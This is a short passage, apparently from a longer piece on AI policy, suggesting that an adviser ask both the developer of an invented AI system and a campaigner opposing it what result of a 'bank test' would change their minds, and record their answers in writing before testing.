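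The Federation of American Scientists suggests questions for anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change their mind and whether it will arrive in time to act on it. An adviser could ask both questions of the invented system's developer and of a campaigner who wants to stop the system, using the bank test as the example. If the developer would release the system or the campaigner would oppose it whatever the result, the adviser should know that before paying for the test. The adviser should also get both sides' answers in writing before the first attempt, since either side may later find reasons to call the test unfair.
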